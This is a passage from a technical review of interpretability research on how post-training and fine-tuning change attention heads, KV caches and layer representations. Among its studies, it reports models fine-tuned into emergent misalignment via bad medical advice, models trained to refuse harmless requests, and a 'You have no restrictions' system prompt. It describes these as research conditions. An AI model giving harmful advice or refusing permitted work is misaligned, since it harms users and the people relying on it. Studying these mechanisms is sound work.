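| Mistral-7B post-trained | 48% | 52% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 63% | 106% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B post-trained | 44% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B base | 74% | 134% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B post-trained | 52% | 69% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 124% | 96% |

The last three models are a base model and two post-trained versions of it. The two post-trained versions differ from each other more than the first differs from the base. There are only three base models, and the share of reversed responses varied a lot between groups of subjects in some of the other models. Still, the share rose after post-training in every case.

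This test moves the model's state by the same distance along the direction for every question, so it measures how strongly the model responds to the direction separately from how strongly it encoded its first answer along it. The response predicted coupling in 19 of the 20 models tested, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.95. The strength of the encoding hardly predicted coupling (−0.14 to 0.29). The differences in coupling therefore arise mostly after the model has encoded its first answer.

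However, the test does not separate selection from readout. Attention weights are never negative, so a single head cannot turn support for "Yes" into opposition just by reading the answer token more or less strongly. A reversal requires a different balance between heads with opposite effects, a change in the content they read, or a change in later layers. Recording the heads' attention patterns in both versions of a model would help distinguish these explanations.

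Changing only the system prompt changed the response of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The share of pairs with positive coupling was 12% with the survey prompt and 81% with a prompt that described the model as a helpful assistant. Armstrong scored each head by its contribution relative to the coupling. The scores under the two prompts had a correlation of −0.31, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 in the five other models tested this way. Armstrong describes the change in Qwen as a reversal of the reading circuit's sign.

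The individual heads may not have reversed, though. The ten heads that accounted for 124% of the coupling under the survey prompt accounted for −70% under the assistant prompt. Since coupling was mostly negative under the survey prompt and mostly positive under the assistant prompt, both figures suggest that these heads pushed the second answer away from the first. Other heads were already pushing the opposite way under the survey prompt, because disabling the top ten reversed the coupling and left it at 27% of its original size. The assistant prompt may only have changed which group had the larger effect. These shares are fitted across many pairs, so confirming this would require testing individual heads under both prompts.

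### Instructions and worked examples

A prompt can convey a task by describing it ("Map a country to its capital city") or by giving examples ("Japan: Tokyo; Chile: Santiago"). Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether models use the same attention heads for both. They took each head's average output on prompts that made the task clear and patched it into prompts that did not. To make the unclear prompts, they shuffled the answers in the examples and replaced the instructions with unrelated text or an instruction for a different task. They scored each head by how much patching in its output raised the probability of the correct answer.

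In Llama-3.2-3B, 7 of the top 20 heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for examples, and in Llama-3.1-8B, 4 were. Chance would produce an overlap of less than one, so the two sets are related but mostly distinct. Part of the difference may come from the unclear prompts, because a prompt with shuffled answers still shows that there is a task and what form the answers take. Heads that detect these things would not score highly on the examples.

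The overlap was the same in the base and post-trained versions of each model. In the base models, the heads that ranked highly only for instructions were on average several layers deeper than those that ranked highly only for examples. In the post-trained models, the two groups were at nearly the same average depth.

Davidson and colleagues also summed the top heads' average outputs for a task to make a "function vector", then inserted it into prompts with no instruction. Vectors made from instructions worked better in post-trained models. In OLMo-2, a model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, these vectors improved after training on example conversations and again after training on preferences between answers, but reinforcement learning added little. Vectors made from examples worked in all four checkpoints. Post-training seems to change which heads respond to an instruction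 and how well they do it, but it has little effect on the response to examples.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) later found much more sharing between instructions and examples in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, a study of 13 models on 17 simple tasks. They used each model's unembedding matrix to convert the output of its heads into word scores, and looked for "lexical task heads", whose top-scoring words describe the task. For example, head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives "cities" a high score when the task is to name a capital, and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. On average, 73% of the lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples.

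This is compatible with the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found in the same model. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the answer and kept the top 20. Yang and colleagues included any head that had a task word among its top ten words on at least 10% of prompts, even if the head had little effect on the answer. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether a model reuses its heads because they define the relevant heads differently.

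To test whether the heads matter, Yang and colleagues then scaled up the heads' average outputs from clear prompts and patched them into prompts such as "Japan:", which name no task. This recovered between 10% and 90% of normal performance, depending on the task. Outputs from instructions and from examples worked about equally well, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not help.

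The same heads also help explain why a prompt's wording affects accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at naming a word's opposite could vary by a factor of four between prompts for the same task. Prompts that produced correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and those heads had larger outputs. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active heads or the size of their outputs rose with accuracy as the prompt gained examples. Scaling up the heads' outputs from successful prompts and patching them into failed prompts corrected some of the failures.

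Here, at least for some tasks, the prompts differ in how strongly they activate the same heads. But the comparison is between prompts within a model, and most of the detailed results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The size of a head's output also depends on both where the head attends and the content it reads there, so it can't be used to separate the two.

In some other failures, the model used the examples but apparently inferred a different task from them. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car. The model answered "America" instead of the manufacturer, Dodge. North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country, and prompts with the missile example activated heads for "country" more strongly and heads for "company" less.

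### A false statement against a stored fact

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B respond when a prompt contradicts what the models have learned. One prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can complete it by repeating "Google" from the prompt or recalling "Apple".

In both models, a few heads largely determined the outcome. The heads that favoured "Apple" and those that favoured "Google" both attended to the position containing "Google", so they differed in what they wrote to the residual stream. The first group favoured "Apple" mainly by lowering the logit of "Google".

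Ortu and colleagues chose two such suppressing heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 small and multiplied their attention to the false word by five. The share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same two heads lower the logit of the correct name in the indirect-object circuit, which suggests that they suppress repeated words in general and are not specific to facts. The intervention is unusual because the attention weights no longer sum to one after the multiplication.

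Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and added Llama-3.1-8B. They first had to correct the data. The original prompts were supposed to include only facts the model could complete correctly, but GPT-2 small ranked the correct answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. With new sets of prompts, the main findings held in the two original models, and the same intervention in GPT-2 small raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%.

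In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was much weaker. One head stood out as favouring the false word, while support for the fact was spread over many heads. Switching off that head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers from 15% to only 22%.

Llama may spread this work over more heads, or the method may have missed the important ones. Dotsinski and colleagues chose heads as the original study did, by applying the unembedding matrix to intermediate states. This can fail if a model stores information in a different form before its last layers. In Llama, the two answers' logits barely changed in the first 15 layers, and about half of their final size appeared in the last layer. Differences between models found this way may partly reflect how well the method works on each model.

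Changes to the prompt mattered as much as changes of model. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the factual answer in 50% of cases without intervention. This suggests the original prompts mostly measured how readily a model completes a sentence it has just seen. Replacing "Redefine" with "Review" lowered the share of factual answers from 5% to 2% without intervention, and from 46% to 31% with the two heads boosted.

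The results also depended on the subject of the prompt. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many of the product names in them contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". In GPT-2 small, boosting the two heads made the model favor the fact over the false word in these two categories and one other, but it still favored the false word in all the rest. Even for GPT-2 small, then, the heads found on the full set of prompts are not a good guide to how the model handles facts in general.

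### Personas and implied identity

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) changed one word in the system prompt to give the model a persona, such as "good student", "bad student" or "Asian student". They tested 16 personas on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in three small models. The effects on accuracy were tiny. For example, the average probability of the correct answer was only 0.0027 lower with personas described in negative terms than with positive ones.

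The patching experiment used only questions that one persona answered correctly and the other did not, and it copied states from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3.2-1B, the largest effects came from the early MLPs (layers 1 to 3) and from attention in the middle layers (9 to 11). The pattern was similar in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Qwen's first attention layer and 18th MLP also had large effects.

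In the first MLP, patching only the position of the persona word had nearly the same effect as patching every position, as expected, because the prompts differ only in that word and the model has hardly moved any information by then. Poonia and Jain obtained results for individual heads only in Llama-3.2-1B. Several influential heads in that model attended more to the persona word when it named a race. When the researchers replaced the early MLP outputs with those for a word such as "good", these heads attended less to the persona word. Changing how the model encoded the word thus changed how much later heads attended to it.

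Users can also reveal their identity without stating it. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used conversations in which a user hints at their race, gender or age, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration, and then asks for five films. They paired each conversation with one that had neutral remarks in place of the hints. They tested five post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on nine identities, using 50 pairs of conversations for each identity.

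Recommendations shifted significantly for seven of the nine identities in each of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, for six in Mistral-7B and for four in Qwen3-8B. Cues that suggested a Black user or a child affected recommendations in every model, while cues that suggested a white user had no effect in any of them.

Yan and colleagues patched activations from the conversation with the cue into the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time, and measured how close the model's next-token probabilities came to those in that conversation. They used the ten highest-scoring layers for their later measurements. This experiment cannot show which words a model used, because the activations at the last position already combine information from the whole conversation. Late layers also have an advantage in the ranking for any model, since patching this position in the final layer always reproduces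 the output from the conversation with the cue.

Recommendations tended to change more when the cued and neutral states differed more at the chosen layers. For cues that suggested a Black user, the correlation between the size of this difference and the change in films that a classifier associated with Black culture was between 0.72 and 0.85 in all five models. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the content of the cues complicates the interpretation. A model that recommends related films after a remark about Kwanzaa may be continuing the topic without representing anything about the user.

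They also took conversations that contained two kinds of cue and removed the average direction associated with one of them from the model's states. In Mistral-7B, removing the gender direction lowered the share of films with gender associations by 17 percentage points and left the share with racial associations almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction from conversations with cues about race and age lowered the share of films with racial associations by 13 points and the share with age associations by 10. Race and age seem harder to separate in Qwen3-8B than gender and race in Mistral-7B, either in the states or in how later layers use them.

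### System prompts

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, tested 20 system prompts on 17 post-trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For 100 user queries, they measured how similar each layer's states were with and without the system prompt. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among states in one set with those in the other. It is 1 if the two sets differ only by rotation and scale. They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95.

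By this standard, the share of layers that the prompts changed ranged from 3.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. Size alone did not explain the differences. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share levelled off at about 19–20% from 14 billion parameters up, while in three Llama models it rose from 36% at 3 billion to 64% at 70 billion. The share also depended heavily on the type of prompt. Across the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50% of layers on average, while prompts about safety changed 7%, hardly more than minimal prompts such as a generic greeting to the assistant role.

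To test whether the changed layers matter, Usama and Chang replaced the states in the five most changed layers with those from a run without the system prompt, and did the same for the five least changed. They used ten coding queries and measured the fraction of output lines that looked like code. A model passed if patching the most changed layers altered this fraction by over 0.01 more than patching the least changed ones did. Sixteen of the 17 models passed.

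This test is lenient, because a difference of just over one percentage point on ten queries can easily arise by chance. The three largest models passed by a wide margin, with effects above 0.42 for the most changed layers and below 0.03 for the others. But even a large margin partly results from the design, because replacing a state with an almost identical one usually has little effect.

The test also provides little evidence about safety prompts, the subject of the study's main conclusion. Usama and Chang argue that models register safety instructions but do not act on them deeply. A probe could tell the types of prompt apart at every layer it was tested on, yet the CKA scores for safety prompts stayed close to 1. But a small change in the states can affect behaviour greatly if it lies along a direction that later layers respond to strongly. Usama and Chang themselves cite earlier evidence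 that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request.

A similar problem affects their claim that restrictive prompts and the prompt "You have no restrictions" use near-identical pathways. The evidence is that the two kinds of prompt change the same layers by similar amounts, with an average correlation of 0.997, but they could still change those layers in opposite directions. To show that the pathways are the same, researchers would have to patch states between the two conditions and find that the model's refusals did not change.

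### What a match between heads can prove

Researchers have also found attention heads that follow a user's stated opinion in several model families. This similarity across models is informative only if the heads pass a test they could have failed, because any ranking of heads produces a top ten, even in a model where no head matters much. Armstrong's comparison is stronger than most in this respect because it tested the chosen heads on new subjects and compared them with random heads.

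If the same patching experiment gives the same result in separately trained models, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Researchers can also predict that it will hold in the next model and check. But the heads may still perform different computations. A head in one model might copy the user's answer to the last position, while a head in another carries only a signal that the user disagrees. If the experiment used only one kind of prompt, patching either head's output could have the same effect on each model's answer. Varying the prompts, or patching queries, keys and values separately, would distinguish these heads.

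Matching heads also cannot explain why two model families behave differently. The models differ in training data, size, tokenizer and chat format, and any of these could affect how later layers use the heads' output. A failure to find matching heads is also hard to interpret, because the second model may lack the mechanism, spread it over more heads than the researchers tested, or have backup heads.

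Base models and their post-trained versions can be compared more closely because their heads correspond. For example, Mistral-7B's share fell from 124% to 52% after post-training, which could mean that the same ten heads have less influence or that different heads now account for part of the effect. Patching the base model's ten heads in the post-trained version would help distinguish between these explanations.

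## Swapping internal states between related models

When two models start from the same pretrained weights, a researcher can run both on the same prompt and copy an internal state from one into the other. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, called cross-model activation patching, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Unlike ordinary patching, which copies states between runs of one model on different prompts, it keeps the prompt fixed, so the copied state differs from the one it replaces only because of further training.

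Prakash and colleagues investigated why training on arithmetic had made Llama-7B better at an unrelated task. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ended with an unfinished sentence like "Box F contains the". Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, did so 82% of the time.

When the researchers replaced the outputs of all but 72 heads in the base model, Llama-7B, with averages, its accuracy matched that of the full model. The same 72 heads reached 73% accuracy in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B, both higher than the full Llama-7B. Some of these heads first detect the correct object's position in the list, others then carry this position to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to attend to the object and copy it into the answer.

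The researchers then copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the last group raised its accuracy to the level of the arithmetic models. That alone is weak evidence of where the improvement starts, because these outputs already reflect what earlier heads did in the donor. Copying the outputs of the heads that carry the position also helped substantially, which is better evidence. Those heads shape the queries of the last group, so a better position signal apparently let Llama-7B's own heads select the right object more often. Prakash and colleagues think the last group also writes a stronger representation of the object, but patching head outputs cannot show how much each change contributes to the gain.

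A small exploratory test in 2026 copied head outputs the other way, from the original model into a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. A search over heads and slices of MLPs selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. Without the patch, 3 of the fine-tuned model's 36 answers were safe and 29 were unsafe, according to an AI judge that did not know which model had written them. With the 17 heads' outputs copied from the original model, 27 were safe and 1 was unsafe, close to the original model's 30 safe and 1 unsafe. A similar patch in Llama-3.1-8B raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original.

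The fine-tuning reportedly changed only MLP weights. If so, the 17 heads have the same weights in both models, and their outputs differ only because earlier layers feed them different states. The test used one training run per model. The patch also raised the model's score on unrelated science questions far more than patching random heads did, so part of the effect may not be specific to medicine. Nobody copied the harmful model's head outputs into the original, so the test gives no evidence on whether these heads could produce the bad advice as well as remove it.

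### Why the states are compatible

Fine-tuning starts from a base model that already stores information along certain directions, and it usually changes the weights only a little. One popular method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Still, fine-tuning may not preserve those directions. Prakash and colleagues noted that their fine-tuned models could have come to encode information in different directions or at different scales. They took the success of the patch as evidence that this hadn't happened.

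A failed patch is harder to interpret, since the recipient may lack the rest of the mechanism or may be unable to use the donor's states. Later studies therefore check compatibility separately. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, first copied each model's states back into itself and got exactly the original output, which shows that the software works. Zhou then looked for a rotation to align each base model's states with those of its post-trained version. Applying this rotation to new prompts hardly changed the average effect (1.615 logits, versus 1.609 without it), so the models in each pair were not using rotated copies of the same axes.

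Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, built hybrids from the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another, and checked that they still predicted ordinary text well. Laubrock also compared the checkpoints' states with CKA, the similarity measure that Usama and Chang used for system prompts. In three model families, the CKA between states before and after post-training was 0.97 to 0.999 at the positions of a text, but as low as 0.44 at the position where the model forms its answer. CKA tends to be high when there are few texts and many dimensions, so a score near 1 is weak evidence that two sets of states are the same, but the difference between positions is still informative. In Gemma 3, even the states at the positions of the text had changed noticeably.

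This question also matters to engineers, because a model that could reuse another's KV cache would not have to process a shared prompt again. *KVShareArena* (2026) points out that two models with different weights produce different keys and values for the same text, even if their architecture and tokenizer match. *DroidSpeak* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned model loses accuracy when it reuses a sibling's entire cache, though it still does better than the sibling. Only a small subset of layers is sensitive to the exchange.

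Swapping internal states between models of different sizes requires translating them first. In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map from the key-value cache of Qwen3 14B to that of Qwen3 32B. The best single layer of the smaller model explained 56% of the variance in the larger model's keys but only 32% in its values. Combining several layers raised these figures to 79% and 65%. Models that share pretrained weights need no such map, so there is no risk that a map has added or removed information.

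### Exchanging the KV cache

Loos and Eberle used cache swaps to find out whether a fine-tuned behaviour depends on how the model processes the prompt or on how it generates the answer. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, all already post-trained as assistants, and used LoRA to teach each of them 12 behaviours, one per fine-tune:

- **Conventions:** always answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer.
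- **Dispositions:** endorsing users' false claims about geography, and three kinds of misalignment that came from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.
- **Capabilities:** extracting records as JSON, parsing sentences into a formal structure, and writing out the pronunciation of Georgian and of Hungarian words.

Loos and Eberle swapped caches between the original model and the fine-tuned model, so that each answered using the other's cache. They swapped the cache for the whole prompt except its last token, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and every token of the answer. In the last case, both models ran side by side. The answering model (the recipient) generated each token, and the other model (the donor) then supplied that token's keys and values for later positions to attend to.

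Most of the conventions transferred with the cache. The original models answered in German or refused harmless requests when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned models mostly stopped doing so when given the original's. Most dispositions also transferred, as long as the swap included the last prompt token. For example, the Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the original never did. When the original used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time.

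With the fine-tuned models' cache, the original models still could not extract JSON records or parse sentences, and they improved only partly at pronunciation. The fine-tuned models kept most of these skills when they used the original models' cache for the prompt. They did much worse at JSON extraction and parsing when the swap also included the answer, but the drop in parsing was partly a general breakdown, since 17% to 41% of the answers ended in repetition loops.

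Each behaviour can thus have one of four outcomes, depending on whether the fine-tuned cache is sufficient to produce it in the original model and whether the fine-tuned model relies on that cache:

| | Fine-tuned cache is sufficient | Fine-tuned cache is not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned model relies on it** | German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, endorsing false claims, reasoning (Qwen) | Misalignment in Qwen, if the swap omits the last prompt token |
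| **Fine-tuned model does not rely on it** | Reasoning (Llama) | JSON, parsing, both pronunciation tasks |

The two directions correspond to denoising and noising in ordinary patching. The fine-tuned cache and fine-tuned weights form an AND arrangement in the top right cell and an OR arrangement in the bottom left cell. Llama's step-by-step reasoning is a less clean example of an OR, because the original Llama already reasoned in a noticeable share of its answers.

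A simple prompt can make the original models follow any of the four conventions, whereas the capabilities were skills they struggled with. The fine-tuned cache may therefore work much like an added instruction, which a model can follow only if it already has the ability. Loos and Eberle suggest something similar, comparing this kind of fine-tuning to learned steering. They also cite other work in which keys and values trained to carry a skill matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, so their result describes what ordinary fine-tuning writes into the cache and doesn't show that a cache can never carry a skill.

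### A few positions carry most of the effect

Loos and Eberle extended the swap one token at a time to find out which parts of the prompt matter. At each step they scored the recipient's next-token probabilities from 0 (the same as the unpatched original model's) to 1 (the same as the unpatched fine-tuned model's).

In Qwen2.5, the scores for several conventions and two kinds of misalignment rose quickly as the swap extended through the default system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and the chat-template tokens around it. Adding the user's message usually made little difference. Adding the template tokens between that message and the answer raised the scores again, moderately for most conventions and strongly for the two kinds of misalignment. Most of this second rise came at the last token of the prompt.

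Qwen3.5 ran without a system prompt. For its conventions and dispositions, almost all of the shift occurred at the template tokens just before the answer. When the original model was given the fine-tuned model's cache for everything up to the end of the user's message, it still scored only 0.02 to 0.17.

These influential tokens were the same in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning stores a behaviour at positions where the tokens are always the same. Because of causal masking, the keys and values of a system prompt don't depend on the user message that follows, so they can only hold something constant, such as a tendency to answer in German. The last prompt token can attend to the whole question, which may be why dispositions that show up in the content of an answer depend more on that token.

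The score compares probabilities along an answer the donor has already written, and it can change because the recipient moves away from both models. Despite these weaknesses, the results broadly agree with the behaviour Loos and Eberle measured in freely generated answers.

### Stronger training and the cache

How much a fine-tuned model relies on its own cache depends on how it was trained. Loos and Eberle varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, for the Qwen2.5 model that answers in German. They used swaps of the whole prompt except its last token:

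| Training | Learning rate | German answers when the fine-tuned model reads the original's cache |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 | About 0% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 64% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 86% |
| All weights | 0.000001 | About 0% |
| All weights | 0.00001 | 60–62% |
| All weights | 0.00003 | 97% |

Training all the weights had about the same effect as LoRA with a learning rate eight times higher. The main results for the 12 behaviours come from LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001, so they probably overstate how much conventions depend on the cache in models with heavier post-training. Capabilities, however, did not move with the cache even at higher learning rates. At 0.0001, the original model still produced no correct JSON records or parses when given the fine-tuned model's cache.

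In the other direction, the fine-tuned cache made the original model answer in German at every learning rate except the highest ones used to train all the weights. At 0.00003, the fine-tuned model nearly always answered in German, but the original model did so only 21% of the time when given the fine-tuned cache. Loos and Eberle conclude that the behaviour then arises mostly during generation. But the same result could occur if such heavy training had changed how the model encodes text, because the original might no longer be able to use the cache properly.

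### Keys and values move together

A cache swap can't show by itself whether fine-tuning changed selection or content. Suppose that a head in the original model reads two positions with equal scores, so that each gets a weight of 0.5. The first position's value would add 2 to the logit of a German word at full weight and the second's would add nothing, so the head adds 1. The fine-tuned cache could raise this in two ways:

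| What the fine-tuned cache changes | Weight on first position | Its value | Head's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| The key, which raises the score by 2 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| The value | 0.50 | 3.52 | 1.76 |

The swap replaces keys and values together, so the researcher sees only their combined effect, the final 1.76. Swapping only the values would not fully separate where heads attend from what information they take from there, because changing an early head's values also changes later heads' queries, and so where those heads attend. To separate the two, a researcher has to fix or exchange the attention patterns themselves.

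Loos and Eberle did not swap keys and values separately, but they cite a study by Lin and colleagues that reused base models' caches in instruction-tuned versions. Most of the tuned models became more harmful, and reusing the values had more effect than reusing the keys. This suggests that the content held in the values accounts for more of the difference between base and tuned models, at least for safety training. Most of Qwen3.5's layers use linear attention, so keys and values cannot be swapped separately there.

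### What a model represents and what it answers

Laubrock combined several kinds of exchange to test whether post-training changes what a model represents or how its answers use it. In the main task, a model read a German text and judged whether a human or an AI had written it. There were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. The models were six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus lines, and their post-trained versions. (Laubrock counts the two sizes of Gemma 3 as separate families.)

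Laubrock scored each text by the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human" as the model's answer. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well these scores separate the two kinds of text:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and *z* converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and an AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1. The measure does not depend on the model's threshold for choosing between its two answers, so a model that calls every text human can still have a high d′ if it does so less confidently for AI texts. A negative d′ means AI texts tend to score lower than human texts.

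Probes separated the two classes well in every model, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did as well or better, so word frequencies are enough to separate the classes. The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and often below it. On identical prompts, d′ was lower after post-training in 14 of 18 comparisons, with an average drop of 0.34.

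The average drop was about the same across three wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three. In most conditions the models also gave nearly every text the same answer, so the finding is mainly about how their confidence varied.

### Joining layers from two checkpoints

Checkpoints from each stage of post-training are public for OLMo 2 and Apertus. On the textbook summaries, sensitivity (d′) fell in both models at the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example conversations. It fell from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2, whose base model was already no better than chance.

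To find which layers were responsible for the change, Laubrock used model stitching, which runs the lower layers of one checkpoint and passes the residual stream to the upper layers of the other. Both models have 32 layers. The result depended mainly on the lower layers, so post-training changed more than how the last layers produce an answer. In Apertus, d′ was 0.59 with the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT checkpoint, and −0.50 with the two swapped. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the full drop, and the first 16 base layers were enough to undo it.

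Two of these numbers lie outside the range of the models that supplied the layers. The hybrid with 8 SFT layers did much worse than the Apertus SFT checkpoint, and the one with 8 base layers did somewhat better than the base model. With only the first layer from the SFT checkpoint, d′ rose to 0.73. Of the 18 hybrids in each model family, 6 for Apertus and 4 for OLMo 2 fell reliably outside their parents' range. Because such a hybrid is a new model that has its own effects, it can show that certain weights are enough to shift the judgment, but the size of the shift doesn't measure what those weights do in either parent.

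As a control, Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints together and had the hybrids judge whether factual statements were true, a judgment that post-training had hardly changed. Almost all of these hybrids stayed within or close to their parents' range, so stitching does not disrupt every judgment. But the models judged the factual statements confidently, while their judgments of the summaries were close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. A better control, which Laubrock did not run, would use a near-chance judgment that post-training had left unchanged.

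### Exchanging states position by position

Laubrock next exchanged the residual stream after a single layer, at chosen positions only. The prompt gave an instruction, then the text, then the question. At layer 16, halfway through the network, the results on the textbook summaries were clear:

| Recipient | d′ unpatched | With donor's states at the text | With donor's states after the text | Donor's own d′ |
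|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 | −0.04 |
| Apertus SFT | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| OLMo 2 base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

For OLMo 2, the text column gives the range over all 12 layers Laubrock tried. Swapping the states at the question and the answer cue transferred the difference between the checkpoints from one to the other, but swapping the states of the text itself had no effect.

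By layer 16, however, the later positions have already received information from the recipient's own version of the text, so replacing the text's states there may come too late. In Apertus, replacing them at layers 6 to 12 transferred between about a quarter and two thirds of the difference, depending on the layer and direction, but replacing them at layer 14 or later transferred none. In OLMo 2, replacing them had no effect at any depth. In the lower layers of both models, the states of the instruction before the text also carried part of the difference.

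Post-training seems not to have changed how OLMo 2 encodes these texts, but it apparently changed Apertus's encoding somewhat. Laubrock calls the rest a change in readout, which covers everything that happens after the model has encoded the text, including how strongly later positions attend to it. The states at those positions contain information gathered in earlier layers, so replacing them transfers the results of the donor's selection and later processing together. Laubrock also notes that post-training could have changed either what the question retrieves or how the model interprets the retrieved information.

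### Negated statements

Post-training can also improve how well a model uses information it already represents. Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In every base model, probes at the last position separated true from false statements without error, giving a d′ of 4.54, the highest possible with that many statements. The OLMo 2 base model's own answers scored only 0.80, and the Apertus base model's answers tended to be reversed, scoring −0.88. After SFT, the scores rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus. Two other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, already judged the negated statements perfectly.

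The base models may have ignored the word "not". Laubrock trained a probe on ordinary statements and applied it to negated ones. In both base models, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones, as if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly.

Stitching located the improvement in layers 9 to 16 of both models, but patching by position showed that it arises differently in each. In OLMo 2, copying only the SFT checkpoint's states at the statement into the base model after layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. By layer 20, copying these states had no effect, because the information had moved to the end of the prompt. In Apertus, copying the statement's states never transferred more than 23% of the improvement, while copying the states after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10.

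The result for OLMo 2 held when Laubrock put the statement before the question, so that the model processed the statement without knowing the task. SFT had evidently changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new encoding without further training. Comparing probes with answers would have missed this change, because the probe at the last position was perfect both before and after SFT while the answers improved, which looks as if SFT changed only the readout.

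In two Gemma 3 models, the statement's states transferred at most 19% and 45% of the improvement into the base versions. These figures are less certain because the base versions put little probability on either "True" or "False". From about the middle of the network on, the states after the statement carried nearly all of the improvement in all four models.

### Setting the direction through training data

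Post-training worsened the models' judgments of authorship on average, but it improved several models' judgments of negated statements. Laubrock suspected that the training data explain this difference. A search of OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning data found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true and none to judge whether an AI had written a text.

To test the idea, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations from its original SFT data. Some runs added 1,994 judgments of who had written a news article, with either correct or random labels. The resulting d′ values, averaged over three runs, were:

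| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels | No judgments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New news articles | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on about two thousand correct examples made the model much better on three kinds of text and worse than chance on the fourth. In all the versions tested, probes from the base model worked nearly as well as before at the positions of the text, so the encoding there had changed little. They worked much less well at the last position.

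The model probably failed on the chats because the correct labels had taught it to use the features that mark a news article as AI-written, which differ from those that mark a chat message. Because of this difference, a probe that Laubrock trained on news in the base model put the chats in the wrong order. After training with the correct labels, the model's answers to individual chats agreed with that probe, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. They agreed less with classifiers based on word and character sequences in the same news articles.

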